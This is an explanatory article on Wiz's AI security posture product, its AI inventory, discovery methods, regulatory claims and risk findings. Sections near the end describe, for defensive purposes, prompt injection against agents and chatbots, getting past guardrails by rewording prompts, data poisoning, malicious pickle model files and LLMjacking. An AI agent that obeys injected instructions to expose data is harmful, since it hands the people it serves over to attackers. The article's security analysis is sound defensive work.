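# Wiz AI Security Posture Management and its AI bill of materials

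## What Wiz AI-SPM is and how it developed

Wiz AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM) is a set of features in the cloud security software of Wiz, a company founded in 2020 and now part of Google Cloud. AI-SPM lists the AI services, models, software libraries and agents that a customer runs, and flags those that are open to the internet, badly configured or able to reach data they don't need. Wiz calls the list an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), after the parts lists that manufacturers keep. In security, "posture" means the state of a system's defences, as distinct from an attack in progress. Nearly all public information about how the product works comes from Wiz.

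Wiz's customers are organisations that run their software on computing rented from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. When it launched AI-SPM, Wiz (2023) said it had hundreds of customers, including Salesforce, BMW and 40% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. By November 2026, the company claimed more than 65% of the Fortune 100 as customers on its home page, *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*. It now divides its products into Wiz Code, which checks software while developers write it, Wiz Cloud, which looks for risks in what is already running, and Wiz Defend, which detects attacks.

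### The ideas behind the product

A large company's cloud accounts can hold many thousands of machines, databases, storage areas and user identities, and an engineer can add more in minutes. Security teams once bought separate tools to check settings, look for software flaws and review access rights. A cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) combines such tools in a single product. AI-SPM began as an addition to Wiz's CNAPP.

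Wiz built its early success on agentless scanning. The customer authorises Wiz to read a cloud account through the provider's interfaces, so nobody has to install a monitoring program on each machine. (Security engineers call such a program an "agent", which is unrelated to AI agents.) Scanning this way can cover machines that the team does not know about, as well as those that cannot run the program, such as systems managed by an outside vendor. However, a scan shows only the account's state at the time. To see what programs do between scans, a customer has to install a runtime sensor.

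Wiz records its findings in the Security Graph, a database of the customer's resources and the links between them, such as network routes and access rights. In an example from Wiz's launch post for AI-SPM, a data scientist works in a Vertex AI notebook, an online workspace for building models on Google's cloud. The machine running the notebook has a software flaw that an intruder could exploit, and the notebook can read sensitive data. A scanner that only lists flaws would put this one among hundreds of others, but Wiz can use the recorded links to show that an intruder could use this flaw to reach the data. Wiz calls weaknesses that become serious together a "toxic combination", and ITPro, in *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026), called finding them the company's bread and butter.

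AI-SPM is supposed to address shadow AI first. Shadow AI means AI tools and services in use without the security team's knowledge, often because a developer turned on a new service to try something and then kept it. CrowdStrike, a rival security company, reports that one consulting customer had 150 AI agents in its inventory but more than 500 in total. Another customer had over 70 active agents, although it had not approved any agent development. CrowdStrike used these examples to promote a service that finds shadow AI, so they are not a random sample, but they show how far an official inventory can fall behind.

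### The launch of November 2023

Wiz announced the product on 16 November 2023 under the name "Wiz for AI Security", with AI-SPM as the label for what it did. It had five parts:

- The AI-BOM lists AI services, technologies, libraries and development kits in the customer's cloud, without installed software.
- Configuration checks look for unsafe settings in AI services, such as a model endpoint without encryption or a notebook with a public internet address.
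- Data security posture management (DSPM) for AI finds sensitive training data and checks who can reach it.
- Attack path analysis for AI traces the chains of links that an intruder could follow to a model or its data.
- An AI security dashboard puts the most urgent problems in order for developers and data scientists.

Four of the five announced parts extended Wiz's existing inventory, configuration rules, data scanner and attack path analysis from other cloud resources to AI services. This made sense because a notebook with a public address is dangerous in much the same way as any other machine with one. The first version therefore dealt mostly with the cloud resources around a model, and the announced parts did not include monitoring the model's conversations.

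One of Wiz's two main reasons for the launch was its researchers' finding that over 62% of organisations were already using at least one AI cloud service. Yinon Costica, a co-founder, compared AI with the cloud several years earlier, when almost everyone used it but few had a process to govern it. Wiz gave no sample size for the 62% and didn't define use. The figure is also less convincing because four months later Orca Security (2024), another cloud security company, reported that more than 37% of organisations had adopted at least one AI service. It is more likely that the two companies looked at different organisations or counted different things than that adoption fell so far in four months. Both figures support the claim that AI services were common in company clouds by then, but they don't measure how many of those services were at risk.

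Wiz's other reason was an accident at Microsoft, which Wiz researchers had discovered that June and described in September in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Microsoft's AI research division kept a public page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where anyone could get image-recognition models. The download link led to Azure storage and contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to stored files. The token's creator can limit it to one file, to reading only and to a short period. This one gave access to the whole storage account, allowed users to overwrite and delete files as well as read them, and was valid until October 2051.

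The link gave access to 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The token had been on GitHub since July 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but someone renewed it that month for thirty years. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) stressed that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. It also disclosed that its scanning system had caught the link earlier, but the finding had been wrongly marked as a false positive.

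The incident shows that AI teams need the same supervision as other teams, but it is weaker evidence that they needed a separate category of tool. Part of the risk came from how AI teams work. Researchers routinely share very large files, and the models were stored in a format that can run code when someone opens it. An intruder could therefore have used the token's write access to plant malicious code in models that other people trusted and downloaded, though neither company reported that anyone had. But the fault itself was an overly permissive storage link, which any team could create. In September, Wiz recommended that its customers scan for leaked secrets and set rules for storage accounts, and it already sold products for both. Microsoft's scanner had also found the link, so the failure was in how Microsoft handled the finding.

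Wiz also had a stake in the discovery. Ami Luttwak, another co-founder, said in The Record's *Microsoft exposed terabytes of data* that it was part of a broader company initiative on AI security. The product followed two months later.

### The claim to be first

Wiz said it was the first CNAPP to include AI-SPM. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) contradicted this the same day, saying that many other providers had begun to widen their tools to cover AI threats. It named Datadog, Radiant Security, Palo Alto Networks and Orca, but gave no product or date for any of them.

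The dated announcements support Wiz's claim. Orca introduced its AI-SPM, which included an "AI and ML BOM", on 19 March 2024 and made it available that day. Microsoft added AI posture management for Azure and AWS to Defender for Cloud on 6 May. Palo Alto Networks (2024) announced its version on 7 May but did not make it generally available until 6 August. Two of the four companies on SiliconANGLE's list therefore introduced a product by this name after Wiz did, Orca four months later and Palo Alto Networks nearly six. Orca did not dispute Wiz's claim in its March release. The earlier AI work it mentioned there was a set of connections to ChatGPT and similar services, which used AI to help people run Orca's software, not to protect customers' AI. SiliconANGLE may have confused the two.

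Still, which company was first depends on what counts as AI-SPM. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024) described the category as elements of older posture tools, for data, cloud settings and access rights, adapted to AI. If so, the boundary is blurry, because a rival that had long checked machine-learning notebooks for public addresses, as one cloud resource among many, was already doing part of the job without using the name. Announcement dates show which company first packaged and labelled the work, but another may have been doing it earlier.

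Microsoft made its own claim to be first in May 2024, when *Securing cloud-native applications in the age of AI* (Korsunsky, 2024) called Defender for Cloud the first CNAPP to protect AI workloads "across the entire application lifecycle". This does not contradict Wiz's claim, because Korsunsky's definition included detecting live attacks on AI applications, such as prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules. None of the five parts of Wiz's launch detected such attacks. But according to Microsoft's release notes, its live protection was only in limited preview on the day of the claim. Wiz has the better case for having been first among the large vendors with a product sold as AI-SPM inside a CNAPP, a narrow category in which it led by four months.

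### From cloud AI services to AI agents

For its first two years, AI-SPM dealt mainly with AI services that cloud providers host, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, according to *We gained more Wizdom in 2025* (2025), a summary by the technology reseller WWT. In November 2025, at Wizdom, its first user conference, held in New York, Wiz extended AI-SPM to AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools (Wiz, 2025). AI-SPM also began to look for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.

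The extension changed what an inventory has to record. For a model that only answers questions, a security team mostly wants to know where it runs, who can call it and what data it was trained on. An agent may also be able to search a customer database, run code or alter a cloud account, so listing only its name and location leaves out what makes it dangerous. Wiz therefore promised to show each agent's tools, data and access, and to check whether its guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs) were switched on. Posture management for agents and MCP discovery were generally available immediately, while several other products from the conference, including two AI assistants for security staff, were still in public preview.

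In *At Wizdom 2025, Wiz Presents a Broader Vision of Cloud Security*, Montenegro (2025) sees the announcements as logical extensions of the Security Graph rather than a reaction to excitement about AI. Montenegro covers cybersecurity for Futurum, an analyst firm that does or has done business with many technology companies, including those it writes about. This interpretation fits the history of AI-SPM well enough, since Wiz added AI services to the graph as a new kind of resource in 2023 and did the same with agents and their tools in 2025.

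On 23 March 2026, at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, Wiz launched the AI Application Protection Platform (AI-APP), which combines the AI inventory and risk analysis with the detection of attacks as they happen. Wiz called it the "natural evolution" of the CNAPP and argued for it with a hypothetical example. A company runs a customer-service chatbot that can use internal tools. An attacker gets past a faulty login check and instructs the chatbot, which then runs code that fetches sensitive data. The prompt, the agent's use of a tool it was given and the permitted access recorded by the cloud account each look normal in isolation, but someone who sees them together and knows that the login is faulty can recognise an attack.

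A posture check could find the faulty login beforehand, but it would not detect the attacker. AI-APP is meant to close this gap by monitoring prompts and answers, the programs that agents run, and activity in the cloud account. Security Boulevard's *Wiz Launches AI-APP to Tackle ‘New Anatomy’ of Cyber Risk* (2026) described the launch as a significant step for the whole CNAPP market, but the article restates Wiz's description and contains no test of the product. AI-APP also overlaps with AI-SPM. In November 2025, Wiz had already listed runtime monitoring among AI-SPM's features for agents, with a rogue agent on a customer's machine as one example. The clearest additions in March were prompt monitoring and the Workload Explainer, which uses AI to determine how a customer's own AI application is built.

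Wiz has kept adding to its range. On 18 November 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026) reported the launch of a Wiz agent designed to find hidden AI risks in companies.

Wiz still uses the term AI-SPM, but as a description of certain functions rather than the name of a headline product. In October 2026 the product page was titled *AI Security* and used "AI-SPM" in the text to describe what the product did, alongside newer material on agents and attacks in progress. A month later, the home page led with Code, Cloud and Defend, and placed the prevention of "Cloud and AI Risks" under Cloud. AI-SPM was never quite the product's name, since Wiz launched it in 2023 as "Wiz for AI Security". Orca, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks all adopted the AI-SPM label within six months, so it now refers to a type of software that several companies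 sell, which gives Wiz a reason to want a name of its own.

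## How the AI inventory is built

Wiz's AI inventory has separate views for models, agents and their tools, guardrails, identities, and the AI tools that developers use. It groups related entries into "services" and shows who owns each one, so a security team that finds a problem knows whom to ask. Wiz also lets the team mark each technology as approved, unwanted or unreviewed.

Wiz builds the inventory using five discovery methods. Wiz's *Seeing AI Clearly* explains why one method would not be enough. Cloud records identify resources but not how they work together. Code shows what developers intended but not what permissions the program will have. Runtime data shows what a program did but not what else it could do. Wiz gives no detection rates for these methods, so outsiders can't tell how much each one finds.

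### The five discovery methods

Code analysis can find AI before anything runs. Wiz searches the customer's repositories for AI frameworks such as LangChain, calls to models, agents and the tools they use. According to Wiz's *AI Inventory*, Wiz also reads the templates that engineers use to set up cloud resources, so it can catch a publicly exposed model endpoint during review. In April 2026, Wiz added AI extensions for code editors, including GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist, to the inventory. Code analysis suits applications that a company wrote itself, which may not appear as an AI service in any cloud account. But the code alone doesn't show which identity the program runs under or what data that identity can reach, and an agent that picks up new tools after deployment no longer matches its code. A company also rarely has the source code of software it buys.

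For agentless cloud detection, Wiz queries the standard interfaces of AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes (a system for running programs in containers) to list managed AI services, machines with graphics processors, containers that serve models, model endpoints and the stores that hold training data. The provider's own records name many of these resources, so this method involves little guesswork. It also shows where a resource runs and who can reach it. The method is weaker at finding AI that the provider's records don't identify as AI. For example, if a company writes a chatbot in Python and runs it on an ordinary virtual machine, the records show only a virtual machine.

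The AI Workload Explainer is meant for cases like that chatbot. In an example from Wiz, it identifies the agent and its underlying model, connected tools and infrastructure, even if nobody has defined them explicitly. But the result is an AI model's interpretation, which may be wrong for an unusual program. In describing the tool, Wiz gives no error rate and doesn't say whether the inventory marks these entries as inferred.

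Model invocation logs record calls to a model. Wiz describes models as a "natural choke point" because developers can write agents in any language and run them anywhere, but an agent that uses one of the organisation's models has to call it. The logs can therefore reveal agents that the scans missed or that have changed since deployment. They don't show agents that haven't run yet, or calls to models outside the organisation's accounts, such as a model that a developer pays for personally.

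Network and behavioural signals can fill part of that gap. If a program on a company server contacts an outside AI service or a remote MCP server, Wiz can detect the connection even when no repository or cloud record mentions it, provided Wiz can monitor the machine or its traffic. Like the logs, these signals record only what an agent does, so an agent may have permission to delete a database for months without the signals showing it.

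### The snapshot objection

*The AI Visibility Gap* (2026), published by the rival cloud security company Upwind and written by its executive Jake Martens, argues that periodic snapshots work poorly for AI. Martens writes that posture tools sample cloud interfaces every few hours, but a program that calls a model may start and disappear between samples. He criticizes posture tools in general and doesn't name Wiz.

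Martens gives the example of a customer-support assistant that passes every configuration check. The assistant runs a component with an unpatched critical flaw, and its identity can read personal data about every customer in the EU. A nearby MCP server connects it to a second internal system, and it calls an unreviewed outside service. Martens says a configuration snapshot would show none of this. That may be true of a tool that reads only settings, but Wiz's 2023 launch example combined a software flaw with access to sensitive data, and its agentless scans look for both. Of the four problems, the call to the outside service most clearly needs real-time monitoring.

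Upwind's *AI-BOM, AI-Inventory, AI-NHI* makes the stronger argument that a scan of the stored program misses components that end up in memory, because AI programs often fetch libraries when they start and download models on the first call. Upwind combines static and runtime scanning, so the two companies disagree less about method than Martens's article suggests.

Wiz accepts part of the objection. Its *AI runtime security in the cloud* lists short-lived containers among the things that increase risk at runtime. Wiz addresses this by adding logs and the runtime monitoring in AI-APP. According to Wiz's *AI Runtime Threat Detection*, this monitoring links what a program does on a machine to the identity it uses in the cloud. Log entries remain after a container is gone, so Wiz can find traces of a program that no longer exists.

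For this to work, the customer has to enable Bedrock invocation logging and install the runtime sensor. AWS leaves the logging off by default, and an administrator must turn it on separately in each region, according to Cyera and Splunk, whose products also read these logs. For machines that can't run the sensor, Wiz released a partial alternative in public preview in November 2025, which uses local logs to detect threats.

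Logs are most likely to be missing for shadow AI, where their absence does the most harm. An administrator who doesn't know that a team has started using Bedrock in another region has no reason to enable logging there.

### Which providers Wiz covers

Each AI provider organises its models, agents and permissions differently, so Wiz has added support one platform at a time. Several of its announcements are undated, so the table places them relative to others.

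| Platform | Announced | What Wiz lists |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI, Amazon SageMaker and Bedrock, Azure AI services (including Azure OpenAI) | Vertex AI by the November 2023 launch; all of them before the OpenAI connector | AI services, models and the resources around them |
| OpenAI's developer platform | Undated, soon after the 2023 launch | Models, Assistants, fine-tuning jobs, users and training data |
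| Microsoft Copilot Studio | March 2026; later described as in private preview | AI applications and what they connect to |
| Amazon AgentCore, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Salesforce Agentforce | April 2026 | Agents, models and connected tools |
| Claude Enterprise | May 2026, in private preview | Users, roles, projects and datasets |

Wiz supports Copilot Studio through a broader Microsoft 365 connector, which it made generally available while the AI part was still in private preview.

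The Anthropic connector is narrower than the OpenAI one, which covers what developers build. Wiz's *Claude Enterprise Meets the Security Graph* describes a link to Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies activity logs from the version of Claude that companies buy for their staff. Wiz can use these logs to list Claude users and their roles, as well as projects and the data they contain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026) included Wiz among the 28 providers on 25 May. Wiz's announcement doesn't mention applications that developers build directly on Anthropic's platform, although Wiz can cover a company's use of Claude on Bedrock through AWS.

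Wiz's *AI Inventory* states that shadow AI outside the cloud, such as browser-based tools and local experiments, "requires separate governance". The connectors for Claude Enterprise and Microsoft 365 and the detection of code editor extensions now cover some of this shadow AI. But the connectors work only for accounts that the company controls and has linked to Wiz. If an employee pastes customer data into a personal chatbot account on a home computer, none of the five methods is likely to record it.

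### The OpenAI connector and what remains of it

To use the OpenAI connector, customers authorise Wiz to read their OpenAI organisation. Wiz then lists the models in use, the users and the training data. It also lists fine-tuning jobs, in which customers train an OpenAI model further on their own examples, and Assistants, which were custom AI applications with stored instructions and tools. Wiz adds all of these to the Security Graph next to the customer's cloud resources, so it can, for example, link a secret key in a training file to the cloud account the key opens.

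OpenAI has since withdrawn one of these features, Assistants, and is phasing out another, fine-tuning. The Assistants interface shut down on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. OpenAI closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's schedule gives no end date for user accounts or files. As of December 2026, the connector can therefore still list models, users and files, but there are no Assistants left and few customers can start a new fine-tuning job.

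The change also affects which discovery method Wiz needs. OpenAI first advised developers to turn each Assistant into a reusable prompt stored in their OpenAI account, where a connector could in principle have found it. It then scheduled those prompts for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the contents into their own application code. An application that was once a named object in an OpenAI account may now exist only in the customer's code, so Wiz would need code analysis or the Workload Explainer to find it. Wiz requires a customer login to read its technical documentation, so outsiders can't check how it has adapted the connector.

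### What Wiz found across its data

Wiz also uses its discovery data for research. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), published in April, covers hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025. The researchers combined anonymised configuration data and the results of AI discovery with their own security investigations. They found that:

- At least 81% used managed AI services, up from 74% in early 2025.
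- At least 90% ran self-hosted AI software, and at least 63% ran self-hosted AI models.
- Of the organisations with self-hosted models, 68% got at least some of them through third-party software, and 18% got all of them that way.
- At least 57% had self-hosted agent technology.
- MCP servers appeared in at least 80% of environments, and 5% of those environments had at least one server open to the internet.

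The third-party figures best show why an inventory is useful. Together with the 63%, they imply that about 43% of all the organisations had a model that came inside someone else's software. Asking developers what they have deployed or reading the company's own code would miss many of these models.

Wiz describes the adoption figures as lower-bound estimates and not a measure of global adoption, and SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) repeated the caveat. The description is reasonable for the environments Wiz examined, because any AI its scans missed would raise the totals. But 81% may not be a minimum for companies in general. The environments presumably belong to Wiz's customers, who may use more AI than other companies, and Wiz doesn't explain how it chose which environments to include.

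Wiz also applies the 81% to "cloud environments" in one sentence and to "organizations" in another, although a single organisation can have many environments. On the web page advertising the study, Wiz says that 90% run self-hosted models, but the study's figures are 90% for AI software and 63% for models. AI software includes much more than models, and its presence on a machine doesn't prove that anyone uses it.

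### A live inventory and a portable document

Wiz's AI-BOM is a live database that customers consult inside the product, whereas a bill of materials is usually a document. A software bill of materials (SBOM), for example, is a machine-readable file listing a program's components, so that a supplier can give it to a customer or an auditor can check it. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. CycloneDX also has a version for machine learning, which OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* covers.

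Google, Wiz's parent company, makes a free open-source tool called k8s-aibom that produces the document. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) introduced the tool, which runs inside a Kubernetes cluster. It checks container images, settings and start-up commands for signs of AI software, such as programs that serve models, agent frameworks and the databases that AI applications search. It writes what it finds to a CycloneDX 1.6 file. The same cluster state always produces the same file, so an engineer can compare two files to see what has changed.

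Each entry in k8s-aibom also has a confidence level. "Declared" means someone named the model in the settings, "inferred" means the program matched a pattern, and "unresolved" means AI is present but the program can't identify the model. These labels would be useful for the Workload Explainer's results too. But k8s-aibom covers only Kubernetes workloads, and it doesn't trace who can reach a model or what data the model can read, which is the main purpose of Wiz's graph. Messenger criticises commercial platforms for "vendor-specific data models" but presents k8s-aibom as a complement to posture tools.

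According to Wiz's *Guide to Standard SBOM Formats*, its agentless scanner produces SBOMs in SPDX and CycloneDX, so a customer could export the AI libraries that count as ordinary software packages. Wiz doesn't mention an equivalent export for models, datasets, agents or guardrails in its public descriptions of the AI-BOM. The feature may still exist, so a buyer who needs it could ask for a demonstration. At least one other vendor, Mend, documents such an export in *The AI Bill of Materials Report*, with a choice of CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0.1.

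Governments have also begun to recommend AI bills of materials. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain beyond the usual software entries. The guidance is voluntary, but following it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

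### The regulatory claims

In its guide to AI-BOMs, Wiz claims that the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, "require" detailed records of AI components, and that an AI-BOM helps provide them. NIST's framework is voluntary, so "require" is wrong there. Wiz also cites Executive Order 14110 in support, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

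A live inventory helps organisations follow two parts of the NIST framework. The governance section calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, and another section calls for mapping the risks of third-party software and data. The framework also covers matters such as fairness and human oversight, which a list of components can't settle.

As Wiz states, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including details of training data, model design and validation. Wiz's claim that AI-BOMs "capture this information" is only partly right. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the required contents, also requires the reasons behind design choices, test results and an assessment of human oversight. A scan can identify the model and perhaps the training data, but people have to write most of the rest.

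Wiz's own definition of a complete AI-BOM shows the same gap. Software can detect most of what five of its seven parts cover (data, models, software dependencies, infrastructure, and security controls). The other two include approval procedures, intended uses, and accuracy measurements, which often exist only if someone has recorded them. The system's provider, broadly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, is responsible for preparing the documentation. Many Wiz customers only use AI systems that others supply, so the inventory is more useful to them for finding systems that might fall under the Act.

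Google is more cautious than Wiz, describing k8s-aibom as "designed to help" with Articles 12 and 50 of the Act, but its tool's connection to the Act is looser. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically while they operate, and a list of components is not an event log. Article 50 mostly concerns telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, which an inventory doesn't do.

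## How Wiz turns the inventory into security findings

### Checks on single resources

The simplest findings come from configuration rules. Wiz reads a setting from the cloud provider, compares it with the value a rule requires and reports any mismatch. Wiz's two launch examples, the notebook with a public address and the unencrypted endpoint in SageMaker (Amazon's service for building and running models), both work this way. Wiz later described a similar check for whether Amazon Bedrock customers have switched on guardrails that cover both prompts and answers. A guardrail that filters only prompts could still let the model reveal personal data in its answer.

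Some failed checks matter much more than others. A notebook with a public address is exposed to attack by strangers. Wiz also checks whether a Bedrock custom model uses a customer-managed encryption key, but failing that check is less serious because AWS encrypts the data either way, and the rule is about who controls the key.

Wiz also applies rules to source code before deployment. Wiz's *Securing AI Applications From Inception to Deployment* describes one called "Unsanitized User Input in AI Agent Prompts", which flags programs that pass a user's text to an agent without cleaning it first. The rule is meant to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read. But Wiz says that models can't reliably tell a developer's instructions from a user's input, so cleaning the text makes an attack harder without removing the danger entirely.

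A secure configuration does not show that a model behaves well. A bank could run a loan assistant with encryption, guardrails and minimal access to data, and the assistant could still turn down applicants for bad reasons. Configuration rules cover the settings around a model, so the quality of its answers needs separate tests.

### Sensitive data in training files

Wiz's DSPM tool links files of sensitive data to the AI models trained on them. In a typical result from Wiz's *AI Security Assessment Sample Report*, an undated document that shows prospective customers what the product finds, someone has used a data file containing personal information to fine-tune an Azure OpenAI model.

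Neither fact would be unusual alone, since companies keep personal data in many files and routinely fine-tune models. Together they mean that people who are allowed to query the model but not to open the file could get personal details out of the model. For Vertex AI, Wiz also looks for models that were trained on sensitive data and have endpoints open to users outside the organisation. These findings don't show that a model has memorised any of the data. If it has, cleaning the file won't remove the data from the model, and the customer will have to retrain it.

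Wiz also searches training files for secrets, such as passwords and access keys. In its example, a fine-tuning file contains a secret for an AWS user account that can take on an administrator's role. Anyone who reads the file could threaten the customer's entire cloud. A leaked secret is easier to fix than leaked personal data, because the customer can cancel the key and issue a new one, which makes any copy the model has memorised useless.

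Training data also needs protection from tampering, because an attacker who can change the data can influence the model. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The sample report gives the example of a Bedrock model fine-tuned on data from a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, that is open to everyone on the internet. But poisoning requires permission to write to the bucket, and the findings in the example mention only "access". If strangers can read the files but not change them, the danger is theft, which would still be serious because the bucket also contains sensitive data.

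### A worked attack path

The sample report's fullest example connects a virtual machine, a computer rented from a cloud provider, to training data for a Vertex AI model. The machine has a route to the public internet and seven critical vulnerabilities. Its role, the identity under which its programs use other cloud services, has access to the bucket of sensitive data that holds the training data.

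An intruder would first exploit one of the flaws to run programs on the machine. Cloud providers give programs on a machine temporary credentials for its role, and the intruder's programs could request them too. With those credentials, the intruder could open the bucket without guessing a password or breaking encryption.

The attack needs all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What it gives the intruder | Fix that breaks the link |
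|---|---|---|
| The machine is open to the internet | A way to reach it | Remove the public route, or limit who can connect |
| At least one of its flaws is exploitable over the network | The ability to run programs on it | Patch every exploitable flaw |
| Its role has access to the bucket | Working credentials for the bucket | Remove that permission |
| The bucket holds sensitive training data | Something worth stealing or altering | Move or clean the data |

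Any one of the seven flaws may be enough to satisfy the second condition. Written out in full, the path is:

exposure AND (flaw 1 OR flaw 2 OR … OR flaw 7) AND access AND data

Patching six of the seven flaws may therefore leave the path open, while removing the role's access to the bucket closes it in one step. Removing that access is probably the best first fix if the machine doesn't need the bucket, though an intruder could still take over the machine and use it for something else. Taking the machine off the internet keeps outsiders away but doesn't stop someone who has already broken into the same network.

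Wiz ranks the combination above its parts because no part leads to the training data without the others. Wiz's *Understanding and Reducing AI Risk in Modern Applications* applies the same reasoning to AI systems, where a public endpoint may have nothing sensitive behind it and a badly configured model may have no access to sensitive data. Few machines meet all four conditions, so the combination is useful for sorting a long list.

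This way of ranking has weaknesses. A flaw on an isolated machine ranks low today, but it becomes urgent as soon as an engineer gives that machine's role access to customer data. If Wiz misses a permission or a network route, it will rank the flaw too low without anyone noticing. Some problems are serious on their own, such as a bucket of personal data that anyone on the internet can open.

A path on the graph also shows only that an attack is possible. To find out whether an intruder has already used the path to copy the training data, the customer would need the bucket's access logs and a record of which programs ran on the machine. The path may even be a false alarm, for example if a flaw works only with an optional feature that the machine doesn't use.

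### Leaked keys and unsafe model files

The same method works when the asset at risk is outside the customer's cloud. In Wiz's example, an internet-exposed container with a known vulnerability also holds a key to the company's OpenAI account. An intruder who breaks into the container can copy the key and use it from anywhere. Patching the container prevents this, but a key that has already been stolen will work until someone revokes it.

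Criminals use stolen access of this kind to run AI models at the victim's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, including Fireworks AI, Lightning AI and Railway, and had added three more by 3 November. They attributed the attacks to AI agents and said the attacks were leading to LLMjacking at scale. These incidents make the danger of a leaked key credible, but they also point to a limit of Wiz's check. Scanning the customer's own containers won't reveal that an intruder has broken into a supplier that holds a copy of the customer's key.

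Attackers can also get in through a model file. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Those instructions can call other functions, so a file can run an attacker's code while a program loads it. The attack happens before the model answers any questions, as Wiz's *Malicious AI Models* explains, and ordinary code scanners often miss it because a model file isn't source code.

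The sample report shows an Amazon virtual machine running two models whose files contain "risky imports", meaning they call functions that could run arbitrary code. Wiz labels this a malicious model in one place and a suspicious one in another. "Suspicious" is more accurate, because a function that could do harm may have a legitimate use. The customer still has to find out where the files came from and what they do, and until then the safe choice is not to load them.

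Researchers are still looking for better ways to separate harmful files from harmless ones. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) criticise an earlier defence, which writes a separate policy for each software library, for needing a complex set-up and models already known to be safe. They instead train a classifier on features of a file's instructions, which can be read without running the file.

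### What AI agents change

In the Vertex AI example, the intruder has to exploit a software flaw and then run programs on the machine. An AI agent can make both steps unnecessary because it already runs programs and has access to data. An attacker may only need to prompt it, in ordinary language, to use them.

Wiz sorts the weaknesses of its example chatbot, the one from the AI-APP launch, into four layers:

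- Infrastructure and access: the agent has a public endpoint, and a flaw lets people get around the login.
- Model and guardrails: the model runs on a hosted platform with badly configured guardrails.
- Data: the model and the agent can reach internal datasets that contain sensitive information.
- Application: the agent has tools that can read this information and expose it.

Wiz calls this a toxic combination, but unlike in the Vertex AI path, fixing one layer doesn't always stop the attack. Fixing the login keeps out strangers, but a real customer could still type a malicious prompt. Better guardrails would block some of those prompts, but Wiz says attackers can keep rewording a prompt until it works. Removing the agent's access to the sensitive data, or to the tool that exposes it, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

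Wiz also describes the data layer in two ways. In the example above, the agent can look up sensitive data, so the customer can remove its access. In the AI-APP launch post, Wiz says the model was trained on the data, and changing permissions won't remove what the model has learned. A customer with this finding needs to know which case applies.

Wiz classifies each tool by what it can do, with categories that include reading data, modifying systems, exposing sensitive data and executing code. An agent can do only what both its tools and its permissions allow. A tool for deleting customer records can't delete them under an identity with read-only access, unless someone widens that identity's permissions. General-purpose tools are harder to classify. If an agent can use a tool to send any command to a database, labeling that tool "reads data" would badly understate the risk.

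### Testing from the outside

Wiz builds the graph from what it can see inside the customer's account. To check whether an attack works in practice, it also probes exposed AI endpoints as an outsider would, looking for prompt injection and other unsafe behaviour. Its main tool for this is the Red Agent, an AI system that searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Wiz released the Red Agent in public preview in April 2026.

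Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* gives a hypothetical example. A developer builds a test version of a chatbot, lets anyone use it without logging in and connects it to a bucket with a copy of real user data. The developer then forgets to delete the chatbot. The Red Agent finds the new web address, talks to the chatbot and tries several attacks, including prompt injection. One succeeds and gives the Red Agent access to the bucket. The Red Agent sends the result to the Security Graph, where Wiz marks it as critical, and the company can shut the chatbot down.

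A successful attack is much better evidence than a path on a graph, because it shows that the flaw can be exploited. A failed attack is less informative, because the same model can respond differently to two versions of a prompt, and a hundred failures don't rule out success on the next attempt. Wiz claims on its home page that the Red Agent "discovers every attack path", which no series of tests could prove.

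If the Red Agent confirms a flaw in a live application, Wiz can trace it to the line of code that caused it. The Green Agent then drafts a fix for a developer to accept.

Wiz also imports findings from three other security companies. TrojAI and Pillar Security attack a customer's AI systems and report which attacks worked, such as prompts that got past the safety rules or made the model leak data. Wiz combines these results with its data on the surrounding cloud, so a team can see whether a chatbot that is vulnerable to a prompt can also reach customer records. Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites and applications, contributes a list of the AI endpoints that its AI security product protects. The list helps a team find unprotected endpoints but doesn't show how well the protection works. Cloudflare says the arrangement is for mutual customers, so a company that doesn't use its filter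 doesn't benefit.

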